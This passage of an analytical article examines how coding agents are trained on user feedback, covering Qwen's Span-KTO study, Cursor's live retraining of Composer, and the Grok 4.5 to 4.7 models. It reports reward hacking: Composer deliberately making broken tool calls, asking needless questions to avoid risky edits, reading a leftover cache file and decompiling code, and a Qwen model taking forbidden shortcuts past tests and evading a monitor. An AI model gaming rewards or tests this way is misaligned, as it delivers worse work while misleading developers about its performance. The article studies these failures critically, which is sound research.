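| SWE-bench Multilingual | about 37.8% | 45.6% | 7.8 |
| Aone-bench | 14.8% | 28.1% | 13.3 |
| OctoBench | 62.3% | 67.4% | 5.1 |

The approximate figures are calculated from the published gains and averages.

The score nearly doubled on Aone-bench, the test closest to the engineers' own work. Familiarity with Alibaba's code can't easily explain this, because the plain model was trained on the same conversations. Training on the labels may have instilled preferences specific to the company, but the gains on public projects suggest that it instilled more general habits too.

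Reweighting achieved a good part of the improvement and is much simpler than Span-KTO. The plain model averaged 41.8% over the three SWE-bench tests, the reweighted model 44.4% and Span-KTO 47.8%. The reweighted model scored 67.0% on OctoBench, almost as high as Span-KTO, but gained only one point over the plain model on SWE-bench Verified.

Some of Span-KTO's lead over the plain model could also come from longer training. The 47.8% came from a run of up to two passes through the data. In a separate experiment with the same settings, the best Span-KTO model from the first pass averaged 42.2%, barely above the plain model. *The Verification Horizon* compares the best saved version of each model but doesn't give the number of passes for the plain one.

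β also made a large difference. Halving it lowered the average to 45.5%, and doubling it lowered the average to 43.8%, below the reweighted model's. The researchers appear to have chosen β on the same benchmarks they report, which would make the best result somewhat higher than it would be on a fresh test. Still, the model did better than plain fine-tuning at all three values.

### Throwing away rejected work made the model worse

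The Qwen team tried using complaints to filter the training data. They gave rejected responses a weight of zero and trained on the rest, but the average SWE-bench score fell.

| Weight on rejected responses | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 (discarded) | 37.2% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 1.0 (plain fine-tuning) | 41.8% |

Removing whole conversations that had ended in failure or that the user had abandoned didn't help much either.

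The researchers' explanation, that rejected responses still contain useful material, is plausible. In the invoice example, discarding the first response would also throw away the correct rounding fix, and discarding every such response would probably remove many of the harder tasks.

But the explanation doesn't fit all the results. A weight of 0.5 keeps half of the useful material, yet it did worse than a weight of zero. Span-KTO, which never copies rejected responses, did best. The researchers repeated the evaluations but don't report repeating the training runs, so part of this uneven pattern may be chance. The safer lesson is that filtering out rejected work can backfire, so a company should test it before assuming that cleaner data are better.

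Span-KTO's average also rose with the weight on the loss for rejected spans, from 40.5% at a weight of 0.3 to 41.3% at 0.6 and 42.2% at 1.0. This goes against the usual advice to give the rarer label extra weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend enough to make the total weight of good examples 1 to 1.5 times that of bad ones. With 5.7 complaints for every expression of approval, each approval would need 5.7 to 8.6 times the weight of a complaint.

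They allow for exceptions where avoiding bad results matters most, and coding agents may be one, since a single bad edit can ruin an otherwise sound repair. The neutral responses may also supply good examples, so that the extra weight doesn't have to make up for a lack of them. Weights above 1.0 might have done better, but the published experiment didn't test them.

### What the comparison leaves open

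All three models learned from the same conversations, so comparing them shows how much the labels added. The paper doesn't report the model's score before training, so we can't tell how much the conversations themselves added. If the model started at 50% on SWE-bench Verified, plain fine-tuning raised its score by 4.2 points and the labels added another 5.6. If it started at 58%, plain fine-tuning lowered its score by 3.8 points, and Span-KTO ended only 1.8 points above the starting score.

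The paper also has no model trained on simulated tasks for the same amount of time. Elsewhere in the paper, a Qwen-Turbo model trained on test results scored 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers don't name the model they trained on user feedback, so the two models' scores aren't comparable.

Even the value of the labels is less certain than it looks, because Span-KTO also uses a different loss from plain fine-tuning. It compares the model with a frozen copy, limits the influence of each span and stops training the model to imitate about a fifth of the responses that got a reply. Shuffling the labels among the responses and training again would test whether the labels themselves matter. If the shuffled version did nearly as well, most of the improvement would be due to the training method. The reweighted model is some evidence against this, since it improved with the plain loss,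 but that result comes from one of the three weights tested.

### How much of the signal comes from the judge

The judge, Qwen 3.6 Plus, is a strong coding model, and its assessment of the agent's work could influence the labels. Its instructions warn against this. In one example, an agent adds explanatory text where it should have returned only data, and the user doesn't mention the mistake. The judge must label the user's message neutral, however obvious the mistake. If it often failed to, Span-KTO would be training the agent on the judge's standards as well as the engineers'. That might even raise the benchmark scores, since a strong model can recognise a good deal of bad code without user feedback.

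A company could measure this by having the judge rate the same responses without seeing the replies. If training on those ratings worked as well, the company would need only the users' requests, not their reactions. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) has the model being trained, rather than a stronger judge, interpret the feedback on its own past work. It also handles doubtful cases in the opposite way, instructing the model to treat a neutral-sounding reply as negative.

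*The Verification Horizon* reports no comparison of its feedback labels with human ones. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) made this comparison for chatbot conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with human annotators only 55% of the time on whether a message was positive, negative or neither. Qwen 3.6 Plus is much newer and stronger, so it probably does better, but its error rate is unknown.

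Liu and colleagues also trained two older 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Vicuna, with KTO on labels of this kind. On a set of difficult questions, Mistral improved and Vicuna got worse. Training on new answers from a stronger model worked much better. On those difficult questions, it made no difference whether users had complained about the original answers, and randomly chosen conversations gave, if anything, slightly better results.

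Alibaba's engineers probably gave more useful feedback than these chatbot users. Some of the praise in the chat data came from people who had persuaded the model to fulfil a harmful request, so rewarding the replies they praised would teach the model to comply with such requests. An engineer whose program crashes, by contrast, has a concrete reason to complain. Alibaba's result may therefore depend on expert users and checkable work, and might not carry over to a general assistant.

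### One round of training on old conversations

The Qwen team present user feedback as the key to a data flywheel, but their experiment covers only one cycle. They labelled recorded conversations and trained on them, and they acknowledge that this use of feedback is still "passive and offline". They don't say which models produced the recorded responses, so it is unclear how close the data were to on-policy.

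They also don't report giving the Span-KTO model back to the engineers. The closest test had a language model score the agent's behaviour on SWE-bench Verified, using the same six categories as the complaints. On tasks it failed to solve, the agent scored 34.5% higher than the plain model for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication. On solved tasks, no category improved by more than 6.8%. This suggests the agent learned to waste less effort and explain itself better when it was stuck. Users would presumably welcome that, but none took part in the test.

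A second round would also use different data. More than half of the original complaints were about faulty execution. If the new agent makes fewer such mistakes, the engineers may complain less and so provide fewer clear labels, or they may give it harder work and complain as often as before.

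## Cursor Composer: retraining an agent on live use

Alibaba's experiment ended after one round of training on old conversations, whereas Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, several times a day on people's reactions to the latest version. Jackson and colleagues described this loop, which they called "real-time RL", on 26 March 2026. Cursor first used the approach for Tab and now applies it to an agent that runs commands and edits whole projects.

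### One cycle in five hours

A cycle starts with the current checkpoint of Composer running behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model. Software in the editor records how people respond to the agent's work. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions, converts the responses into rewards, and uses them to adjust the model's weights. It then tests the new checkpoint on several evaluations, including CursorBench, which it built from its own engineers' coding sessions. If there are no significant regressions, Cursor releases the checkpoint and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours, which allows four or five releases a day.

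Cursor doesn't publish the reward. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast interview, only that the company looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about a response. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two such signs, which Cursor uses to compare versions of its harness. One is the "Keep Rate", which measures edit persistence after fixed periods. For the other, a language model reads the user's reply. A pasted error message suggests dissatisfaction, and a move to the next feature is strong evidence of success. (Alibaba's judge would often call the second reply neutral.)

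Composer's reward probably relies on similar signs, but only those that appear quickly. Users currently respond within an hour after the agent suggests an edit.

### Why Cursor wanted real users

Cursor already trains Composer in simulated coding environments, but users are harder to simulate than computers. Simulated users introduce errors, such as the excessive cooperation that Zhou and colleagues found. Cassano gives another reason to train on live use. The model can sometimes distinguish a simulated environment from a real one, and it then tries tricks that it doesn't use with customers.

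Live training can't produce a good agent from scratch because people stop using a bad one and provide no feedback. Cursor therefore teaches the agent reasoning and tool use in simulation first. The live stage is the "cherry on top", according to Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which ran the model for Cursor during training.

Simulation also gives a clearer signal. Suppose the agent attempts the invoice bug 16 times in a simulated environment and succeeds 12 times. If a success earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 0.75. Training can subtract that average from each result, leaving +0.25 for each success and −0.75 for each failure. This adjusts for the bug's difficulty, so each score shows how an attempt compared with other attempts at the same task.

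A live user sees one attempt. If the user complains, the agent may have made a mistake, but the task may also have been unusually hard or the user unusually impatient. The live loop needs such large batches because Cursor can only average out these influences over many sessions, and halving the noise takes four times as many.

### Why old reactions can push the model too far

Cursor could enlarge its batches by reusing last week's sessions, but Jackson and colleagues warn that this makes over-optimisation more likely. Suppose Composer's explanations average 300 words and users prefer about 100. Shorter explanations get better reactions in the logs, so training shortens them. If Cursor keeps training on the same logs after the average reaches 100 words, the explanations will keep shrinking, because few explanations in those logs were too short, so the logs contain almost none of the complaints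 about short explanations that fresh sessions would include.

Keeping the data fresh wastes computing power. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that GPUs sit idle for long periods while the company waits for users' reactions, and that each update has to be very large. In simulation, Cursor avoids most of the waiting by running training and new attempts at the same time, which makes the data slightly stale. Dzhulgakov says a simulated training step takes 5 to 15 minutes. If each five-hour live cycle makes only one update, simulated training makes 20 to 60 in the same time.

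### Small gains for Composer 1.5

Jackson and colleagues report these results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

They don't say whether the percentages are relative. The change in latency must be, since latency is a length of time, which suggests that the other two are as well. Suppose that 59% of the agent's edits had persisted before, like the lines in SWE-chat, and that 20% of replies had been complaints, as at Alibaba. Relative changes would bring these figures to 60.3% and 19.4%, while changes in percentage points would bring them to 61.3% and 16.9%.

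The post also gives no sample size or margin of error. If 20% of replies were complaints, Cursor would need about 63,000 replies to each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a relative fall of 3.13% at the usual 5% significance level. Cursor collects billions of tokens in five hours, so it could probably gather that many replies within days, and the result may well be sound.

The effect of a single cycle would be much harder to detect. If the fall in complaints came from ten equal steps, each step would be a tenth as large, and detecting it would take 100 times as many replies, more than six million for each version. Cursor's tests before each release can rule out a serious decline, but they probably can't show that users will like the new checkpoint slightly better than the last.

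Jackson and colleagues don't say how many cycles the results cover. Ten useful cycles could produce the same table as one useful cycle followed by nine useless ones, so the table doesn't show whether repeated retraining kept improving the agent.

They also don't report how live training affected any independent benchmark. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Composer 1.5's scores as 65.9% on SWE-bench Multilingual and 47.9% on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, but not how much live training contributed to either. There is also no comparison between live training and the same amount of extra simulated training.

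The largest change was in latency, which is also the change that least requires training on live use. The technical report describes simulated training that penalizes the model for using too many words, tool calls and turns, which teaches it to finish easy tasks quickly. Faster answers alone may have made some users less dissatisfied.

### Broken tool calls that escaped the reward

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards without doing better work. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer began to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail.

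If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example scores 0, an honest attempt with a 20% chance of success scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average.

| What the agent does | Easy task, 90% chance of success | Hard task, 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Makes a broken call, which Cursor discards | 0 | 0 |
| Makes a broken call, which Cursor counts as a failure | −1 | −1 |

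Under the original rule, a broken call had a higher expected reward than a genuine attempt whenever the chance of success was below 50%. The model could have learned this behavior without planning it. Each failed attempt makes similar attempts less likely and shifts probability to other actions, including broken calls. Training never discouraged broken calls because discarded examples have no effect on the weights.

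Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples. In the table, an honest attempt now has a higher expected reward than a broken call, as long as it has any chance of success.

The fix depends on identifying whether the agent caused a failed call. A web search may fail because the search provider is down, and penalizing the agent for that would discourage a sensible action. Heule and Katz explain that Cursor's harness already classifies errors by cause, with separate categories for invalid arguments and outages at outside providers. Training could use the same distinction.

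### Questions instead of edits

In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request.

Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works well for Tab because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for a suggestion. But someone who gives an agent a task expects it to do the work. A question from the agent is useful when the request is ambiguous, but only delays the work when the request is clear but difficult.

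In the next table, an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it. The last column shows a possible fix, in which the question also earns the reward for the edit that follows it, minus 0.1 for the interruption. For the ambiguous request, I assume the user's answer raises the chance of a good edit from 40% to 90%.

| Request | Edit at once | Ask, with only edits rewarded | Ask, with the later edit counted |
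|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy (90%) | +0.8 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Clear but difficult (40%) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Ambiguous (40%, or 90% after an answer) | −0.2 | 0 | +0.7 |

The agent does best to ask about both of the last two requests if the reward covers only edits, but only about the ambiguous one if the reward also counts the later edit.

Cursor's actual reward must have been more complicated. The simple version would keep the agent editing on easy tasks, but Jackson and colleagues say a quirk in their reward meant the incentive never reversed. They say the editing rate would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate. They describe neither the quirk nor the new formula.

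Avoiding risky edits can also make edit persistence look better. Suppose an agent makes 80 ordinary edits, of which users keep 70%, and 20 risky ones, of which they keep 40%, for an overall rate of 64%. If the agent replaces six of the risky edits with questions, the rate rises to 65.5%, a relative gain of 2.4%, which is about as large as the one Cursor reported. The agent would also respond faster. There is no evidence that this explains the A/B results, but the results would be more convincing if Cursor had published how often each version edited code.

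### Whether users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues admit that live training gives a model more to exploit, since a flaw in data collection, in the conversion of data to rewards or in the reward itself can become a loophole. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done and will object, so each attempt at cheating in effect alerts the developers to a flaw in the training system.

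Cursor's own cases give this argument only limited support. The broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor discarded those examples, so the model never learned from the annoyance. A user who got a needless question had no edit to reject and might simply have answered it. In both cases the reward hacking persisted until Cursor changed its data collection or its reward. The argument holds, as the post says, "if our reward truly captures what users want", and reward hacking happens when it doesn't.

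Cursor catches cheating in simulation by similar means. While training Composer 2, Cursor noticed the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using only the terminal, so it added rewards to discourage these habits. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model that was supposed to rebuild a deleted feature but recovered a function's signature from a leftover cache file. Monitoring tools also caught this, with no users involved.

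With live use, the company can check the reward against what people go on to do, which it can't do with a test score. If the reward rises while more users abandon their sessions, something is wrong. But someone has to choose which behaviour to watch, and in the meantime customers get the broken calls and needless questions. Dzhulgakov points out that when a simulated attempt fails, the company loses only some GPU time.

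The tests before each release can miss a gradual change. One of Cursor's evaluations for Composer 2 checks that the model doesn't edit code when the user has only asked a question, and a model that edits too little would pass it easily. CursorBench should catch an agent that stops editing altogether, because its typical task requires 181 changed lines. But if the editing rate fell by 1% with each release, and Cursor compared each checkpoint only with the one before, the agent would edit 18% less often after 20 releases, or about four days, without any single comparison showing much change. Comparing new checkpoints with a fixed older one as well would make the drift easier to spot.

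### What longer tasks change

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours before the user looks at the result. Cursor would then get fewer judgments, but each would be on a complete piece of work, which Jackson and colleagues expect to make it clearer than a reaction to a single edit. This is plausible when the user can test whether a finished feature works. But large changes are harder to review, and the vibe-coded sessions in SWE-chat suggest that many people approve them without reading them.

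Longer tasks also conflict with the five-hour cycle. If a task takes four hours and Cursor releases a new checkpoint every five, only tasks that start in the first hour of a cycle finish before the model changes. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the company was shortening the cycle to make training more stable while it worked out the right settings, but would eventually have to lengthen it again.

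Assigning credit also becomes harder, because a mistake the agent later recovered from hardly affects the user's final judgment. Suppose users accept 70% of an agent's results. If a certain mistake cuts that to 20%, about a dozen sessions with the mistake and a dozen without give a good chance of detecting the effect. If the agent usually recovers and acceptance falls only to 65%, a similar chance requires about 1,400 sessions of each kind.

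This weakens the fix for broken tool calls. Counting a broken call as a failure gives a clear training signal when the call ends the session, but if it is one error among hundreds of calls in a session the user likes, the final reward may even make that error slightly more likely. For Composer 2.5, Cursor added hints at the point of the mistake, an approach close to Kleine Buening and colleagues' token-by-token comparison. However, the company describes this as part of the model's main training run and doesn't mention live sessions.

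Jackson and colleagues also hope to adapt Composer to particular organisations by training on their sessions. Those organisations would have to agree first, since Privacy Mode is on by default for teams.

### Later reports and a data theft

Cursor has published little about the loop since. In an interview recorded a couple of weeks after Composer 2 launched, Cassano confirmed that live retraining was continuing but gave no new measurements. The training descriptions in the launch posts for Composer 2.5, Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* and *Introducing Grok 4.6*, and SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) don't report any results from it either. The figures for Composer 1.5 therefore remain the main public evidence of what live retraining achieved.

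Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November 2026, explains that an attacker used a key exposed by Fireworks to copy some of the agent sessions Cursor had kept for training. The sessions were in storage the two companies shared. Most dated from 2025, and all came from people who had Privacy Mode off. The theft affected fewer than 0.05% of those users, but a few sessions contained passwords or access keys that Cursor had failed to remove. The attacker used these credentials to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, and later placed a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, where up to 5,000 people may have downloaded it.

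The stolen sessions came from an archive for offline analysis, not from live traffic. But Cursor responded by moving all its inference off Fireworks, whose technology had delivered the live loop's new weights to the servers running Composer. Cursor would have had to replace that delivery technology to keep retraining the agent every few hours.

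## Composer 2.5 and Grok 4.5: user data beside simulated tasks and more computing power

Live retraining reduced dissatisfied replies to Composer 1.5 by about 3%. Composer 2, which Cursor released in March 2026, scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5. The two results measure different things. Cursor attributes the 17-point gain to further training on code and to reinforcement learning on simulated tasks.

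### More code, then practice in a copy of the product

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor first gave it continued pretraining, in which the model keeps learning to predict the next token, now mostly in code. The model learns how people usually write software, but no user or test judges its work at this stage.

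Cursor used a smaller model to test whether continued pretraining produces a better agent. It gave copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of continued pretraining, then the same reinforcement learning. Copies that were better at predicting Cursor's own code after pretraining earned more reward during reinforcement learning.

To train Composer 2 with reinforcement learning, Cursor copied a codebase into a virtual machine, had the model attempt the same task several times, scored the attempts and made the better ones more likely. The model used the same harness as in the product, and Cursor ran a second copy of its servers to supply the tools.

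Deployment can shape this practice even if it includes no customer sessions. Cursor chose a mix of tasks that reflects the most common uses of its product. It also knew from its engineers' sessions that real requests are short. The median request in CursorBench is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined. A comparison that only withheld customers' sessions from training would not measure the effect of what Cursor had learned by watching people work.

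Cursor also added rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for habits such as writing a to-do list and leaving it unfinished. Someone at the company has to know what annoys users in order to write such rules, but the model can then learn them without any users present.

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model more consistent at tasks it could already sometimes do. If so, its average score should rise, while the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds should stay flat. Both rose for Composer 2, and Cursor concludes that the model can now reach more correct solutions. This is limited evidence, because greater consistency alone can raise both measures. If training raises the success rate on a task from 1% to 10%, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts rises from 15% to 81%, even though the model could already solve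 the task.

### How much the base model brought with it

These are the scores in Cursor's harness:

| | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1 | 38.0% | 56.9% | 40.0% |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2% | 65.9% | 47.9% |
| Kimi K2.5, before Cursor's training | 36.0% | 65.1% | 47.3% |
| Composer 2 | 61.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

On the two public benchmarks, Kimi K2.5 already scored about the same as Composer 1.5, so Composer 2 started from roughly its predecessor's level. Cursor's training then added 8.6 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench and 25.3 on CursorBench.

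Even these gains partly reflect the harness. Moonshot reports 73.0% for Kimi K2.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual in its own set-up, almost the same as Composer 2's score. On that test, Cursor's training may mainly have taught the model to use Cursor's tools as well as it already used Moonshot's. On Terminal-Bench, Composer 2 still scores almost 11 points above Moonshot's figure of 50.8%. Nobody outside Cursor can run the same check on CursorBench, where the gain was largest. The distinction hardly matters to Cursor's customers, who use the model in Cursor's harness, but it matters to anyone who reads the 25-point gain as a measure of new programming ability.

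### Deleting features to make new tasks

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026. Cursor built it from the same Kimi checkpoint as Composer 2, so a better base model can't explain the new model's gains. Most strikingly, Cursor trained it on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had used for Composer 2.

Cursor needed the simulated tasks because Composer had begun to solve most of its training problems, which left it less to learn from. The training compares each attempt at a task with the average of all attempts at it, so the weights don't change when every attempt gets the same result. If Composer succeeds 95% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight succeed in about two thirds of cases. At a success rate of 50%, all eight get the same result less than 1% of the time. Cursor therefore kept selecting and creating harder tasks as the run went on.

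One source of tasks is feature deletion. Suppose the online shop from the invoice example has a large set of tests for its code. An agent removes the code that handles refunds but makes sure customers can still place orders and print invoices. The refund tests now fail and the others pass. Composer gets the damaged codebase and a request to rebuild refunds, and it earns the reward if the refund tests pass again.

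This method needs no bug report or customer. One well-tested codebase can yield dozens of tasks, each known to have a solution, and an agent can make a task harder by deleting more code. But the shop's owners had already decided how refunds should work, and the tests reflect those decisions, so Composer gets practice in building something but very little in finding out what somebody wants.

Digital Applied's *Composer 2.5* (2026) reports that the model gained 11 points over Composer 2 on CursorBench, 6 on SWE-bench Multilingual and 7 on Terminal-Bench. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on a new version of CursorBench, on which Composer 2 must have scored about 52%. The 61.3% in the earlier report came from the old version, so the two reported scores aren't directly comparable. Composer 2.5 also came close to the leading models in outside tests. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that it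 scored 63 on a coding index from the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis, compared with 67 for Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and 65 for GPT-5.5 in Codex.

It is unclear how much of this came from the extra tasks, because Cursor also scaled up training in general and added the hints at the point of a mistake. The effects of more tasks and more computing power are also hard to separate. Cursor never trained Composer 2 twice on the same task. If it kept to that rule for Composer 2.5, it could use more computing power only by finding more tasks or having the model make more attempts at each.

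### When the tests are wrong

Running tests is a quick way to check work and takes little computing power, but it can reward bad work and penalize good work. When tests reward bad work, a model can learn to cheat. Besides the leftover cache file, Composer 2.5 found compiled Java code during training and decompiled it to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to work out for itself.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team trained a model on test results alone. It solved 68.8% of the problems in three SWE-bench benchmarks, but in 28.57% of all attempts it took a forbidden shortcut and still passed. The researchers then added a monitor that checks the commands, network accesses and edits in each trajectory and penalises suspicious steps, such as opening the original fix on GitHub. Between rounds of training, another agent searched recent trajectories for new shortcuts to add to the monitor's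 list.

With the monitor, shortcut solutions fell to 0.56% of attempts and clean ones rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. But the total share of attempts that passed the tests fell to 61.1%, so a company that looked only at the tests would have released the worse model. The clean figure for the monitored model may be slightly too high, because the same kind of monitor used to train it also classified the solutions, and any trick the monitor couldn't recognise would count as clean.

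Tests that reject good work seem to be even more common. Zhang, Xu and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks taken from GitHub, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026). Two AI models examined each condition in the tests. Where they suspected a fault, they wrote an alternative fix that followed the task description and ran the tests on it. The tests rejected a fix the models considered correct in 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks they judged, or 55%. One test relied on a private function that the task description never mentioned.

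The 55% may be somewhat high. When two of the researchers checked 45 of the suspect conditions without knowing the verdicts, both reached the original verdict on 33. If the same share of all the verdicts held up, about 40% of the tasks would still have faulty tests.

The faults measurably harm training. Zhang and colleagues trained one copy of a 9-billion-parameter model on 512 audited tasks and another on 512 original tasks of the same difficulty. The copy trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 higher on SWE-bench Pro. About a quarter of all passing fixes were wrong, but adding tests that caught some of them made no detectable difference.

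Feature deletion could have the same fault, since the tests were written for the original code. If a refund test calls a function by its exact name, a correct rebuild under another name fails. If the task description left out the deleted function's signature, searching for it in a cache file, as Composer did, may have been the only way to learn what the tests required.

### Short of computing power, not of users

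Cursor had been running its live loop for some time when it announced a partnership with SpaceX in April 2026 to train larger models. It wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". Composer 1.5 had used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning as Composer 1, Composer 2 had added continued pretraining, and each increase in computing power had produced a clearly better model.

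The company's statement fits the benchmark results, although any company announcing a deal for computing power has every reason to stress how much it needed it. Notably, the company with the best-documented data loop saw its main shortage as computing power rather than data. It still needs the data to make use of that computing power.

SpaceX's AI business, SpaceXAI (called xAI until July 2026), had the opposite problem. The Decoder's *Musk's SpaceX bets $60 billion on Cursor to fix xAI's coding gap* reports that it owned the Colossus data centres but lagged behind Anthropic and OpenAI in coding tools. It even rented computing capacity to both Anthropic and Google. So computing power alone wasn't enough either. But a lack of data may not fully explain the gap, because xAI was also losing staff, and Cursor could offer engineers and training methods as well as data.

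The April deal gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion. According to tbreak, SpaceX exercised the option on 16 June and completed the purchase on 14 August. 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites SpaceX financial filings showing that Cursor brought in $608 million of revenue between the purchase and the end of September. The price is therefore a poor measure of what the user data are worth, because SpaceX was also buying a large and growing business. In its announcement, Cursor stressed access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world".

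### Grok 4.5: everything changed at once

The first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out on 8 July 2026, before the purchase was complete. It is the clearest case of a company training a leading model on deployment data on a large scale. Cursor says the training data included "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", covering existing software and developers' interactions with agents.

That amount is plausible for a product of Cursor's size. At 32,000 tokens per trajectory, one trillion tokens would be about 31 million trajectories. If the live loop collects 5 billion tokens in each five-hour cycle, it would gather a trillion in six weeks. But Cursor doesn't say how much of the total was ordinary code and how much came from people working with agents. Only the second kind requires an agent that people use.

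Cursor used these data differently from the reactions in its live loop. Its *Grok 4.5 is now available!* explains that the two companies first pretrained a new model and then continued training it on the Cursor data. In continued pretraining, a model ordinarily learns to predict the whole record, including work the user rejected, unless the company removes that work or leaves its tokens out of the loss. The model might also learn which kinds of work tend to draw complaints, which could help it anticipate what users want, though it would still need later training to act on that knowledge. Cursor hasn't published how it filtered the sessions or whether it used acceptances and rejections to do so.

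Much else was new in Grok 4.5:

| | Composer 2.5 | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Kimi K2.5 | New model, size unpublished |
| Computing power | Limited, by Cursor's account | Tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips |
| Data mix | Mostly code | Code, science, research papers, office work and trillions of tokens of Cursor data |
| Simulated tasks | Software, 25 times as many as for Composer 2 | Hundreds of thousands of tasks in software and other professional work |

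Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* mentions the chips, and xAI's launch post gives the number of tasks. In May, Cursor said it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. That model was probably Grok 4.5. Any of these changes alone could have produced a big improvement.

NeuronFeed reports that Grok 4.5 scored 62% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, behind Anthropic's Fable at 66.1% and GPT-5.5 at 64.3%. It came first on SWE Marathon with 29%. These scores reflect the combined effect of user data, simulated tasks and more computing power, and no published comparison isolates the Cursor data. Outsiders can't adjust even roughly for the model's size. The day after the launch, handyai noted in *Model Drop* that SpaceXAI had published neither a parameter count nor a model card, the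 document that usually describes a model's training and tests.

The missing experiment needn't be expensive. Cursor has already compared different amounts of continued pretraining on a small Qwen model, with identical reinforcement learning afterwards. It could use the same setup to train one copy on customers' sessions and another on an equal amount of text from public code and simulated sessions. The result might not carry over exactly to a model the size of Grok 4.5, but it would be much better evidence than a launch chart.

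CursorBench can't settle the matter either, because Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's codebase, as Cursor disclosed in a footnote. The benchmark uses tasks from Cursor's engineers, many of them in that codebase, so Grok 4.5 had an advantage of unknown size. Cursor left the score out of its results and has removed the snapshot from the data for later models.

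This kind of accident is a particular risk for a company that both trains and tests on real work. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* had presented CursorBench as free of contamination because its tasks didn't come from public repositories. That helps when the model being tested was trained on the public internet, but not when it was trained on Cursor's internal data. The larger the collection of internal data, the harder it is to check that it contains none of the test material.

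### Agents that build the training ground

Models need harder problems as they improve, and agents did much of the work of creating these problems for Grok 4.5. Cursor's engineers specified a problem and how to check a solution, then large groups of agents built, tested and refined the environment. Cursor estimates that some environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build.

For the online shop, an engineer might write a page of instructions for a move to new accounting software, requiring that the totals of 10,000 old invoices stay the same to the cent. Agents would do the rest, which would amount to months of labour. Some could write the old system and invent the invoices, others could attempt the move, and others could look for ways to pass the check without doing the work.

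Cursor describes this as one way it used its previous model to speed up work on the next. This feedback loop depends on the work the previous model does, so even a company with no users could have one.

Cursor designed many of the problems to be so hard that even the best models fail. Selecting problems this way is risky because models can also fail when the tests reject correct fixes. In the SWE-Gym audit, among the original tasks that Zhang and colleagues sampled for training, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks the small model never solved, compared with 20% of the tasks it sometimes solved.

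Suppose 10 of every 100 new environments have a broken check that nothing can pass, and 18 of the 90 sound ones are too hard for every leading model. Selecting the environments that all models fail then yields 28, of which 10 (36%) are broken. When Zhang and colleagues added one sentence stating a missing requirement to a SWE-Gym task, the model went from solving it in none of eight attempts to solving it in seven.

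Cursor's agents test the environments they build, which should catch many such faults, and a human engineer decides how to verify the solution. But Cursor hasn't published how many environments it rejected or how often the checks were wrong. SpaceXAI also graded some tasks with a language model, whose judgments can't be checked just by rerunning the code.

### Grok 4.6 and 4.7

Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, five weeks after Grok 4.5. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI attributes much of the improvement to a longer training run that used an AI-generated dataset. Cursor says the new model matched GPT-5.6 Sol on an index of nine benchmarks.

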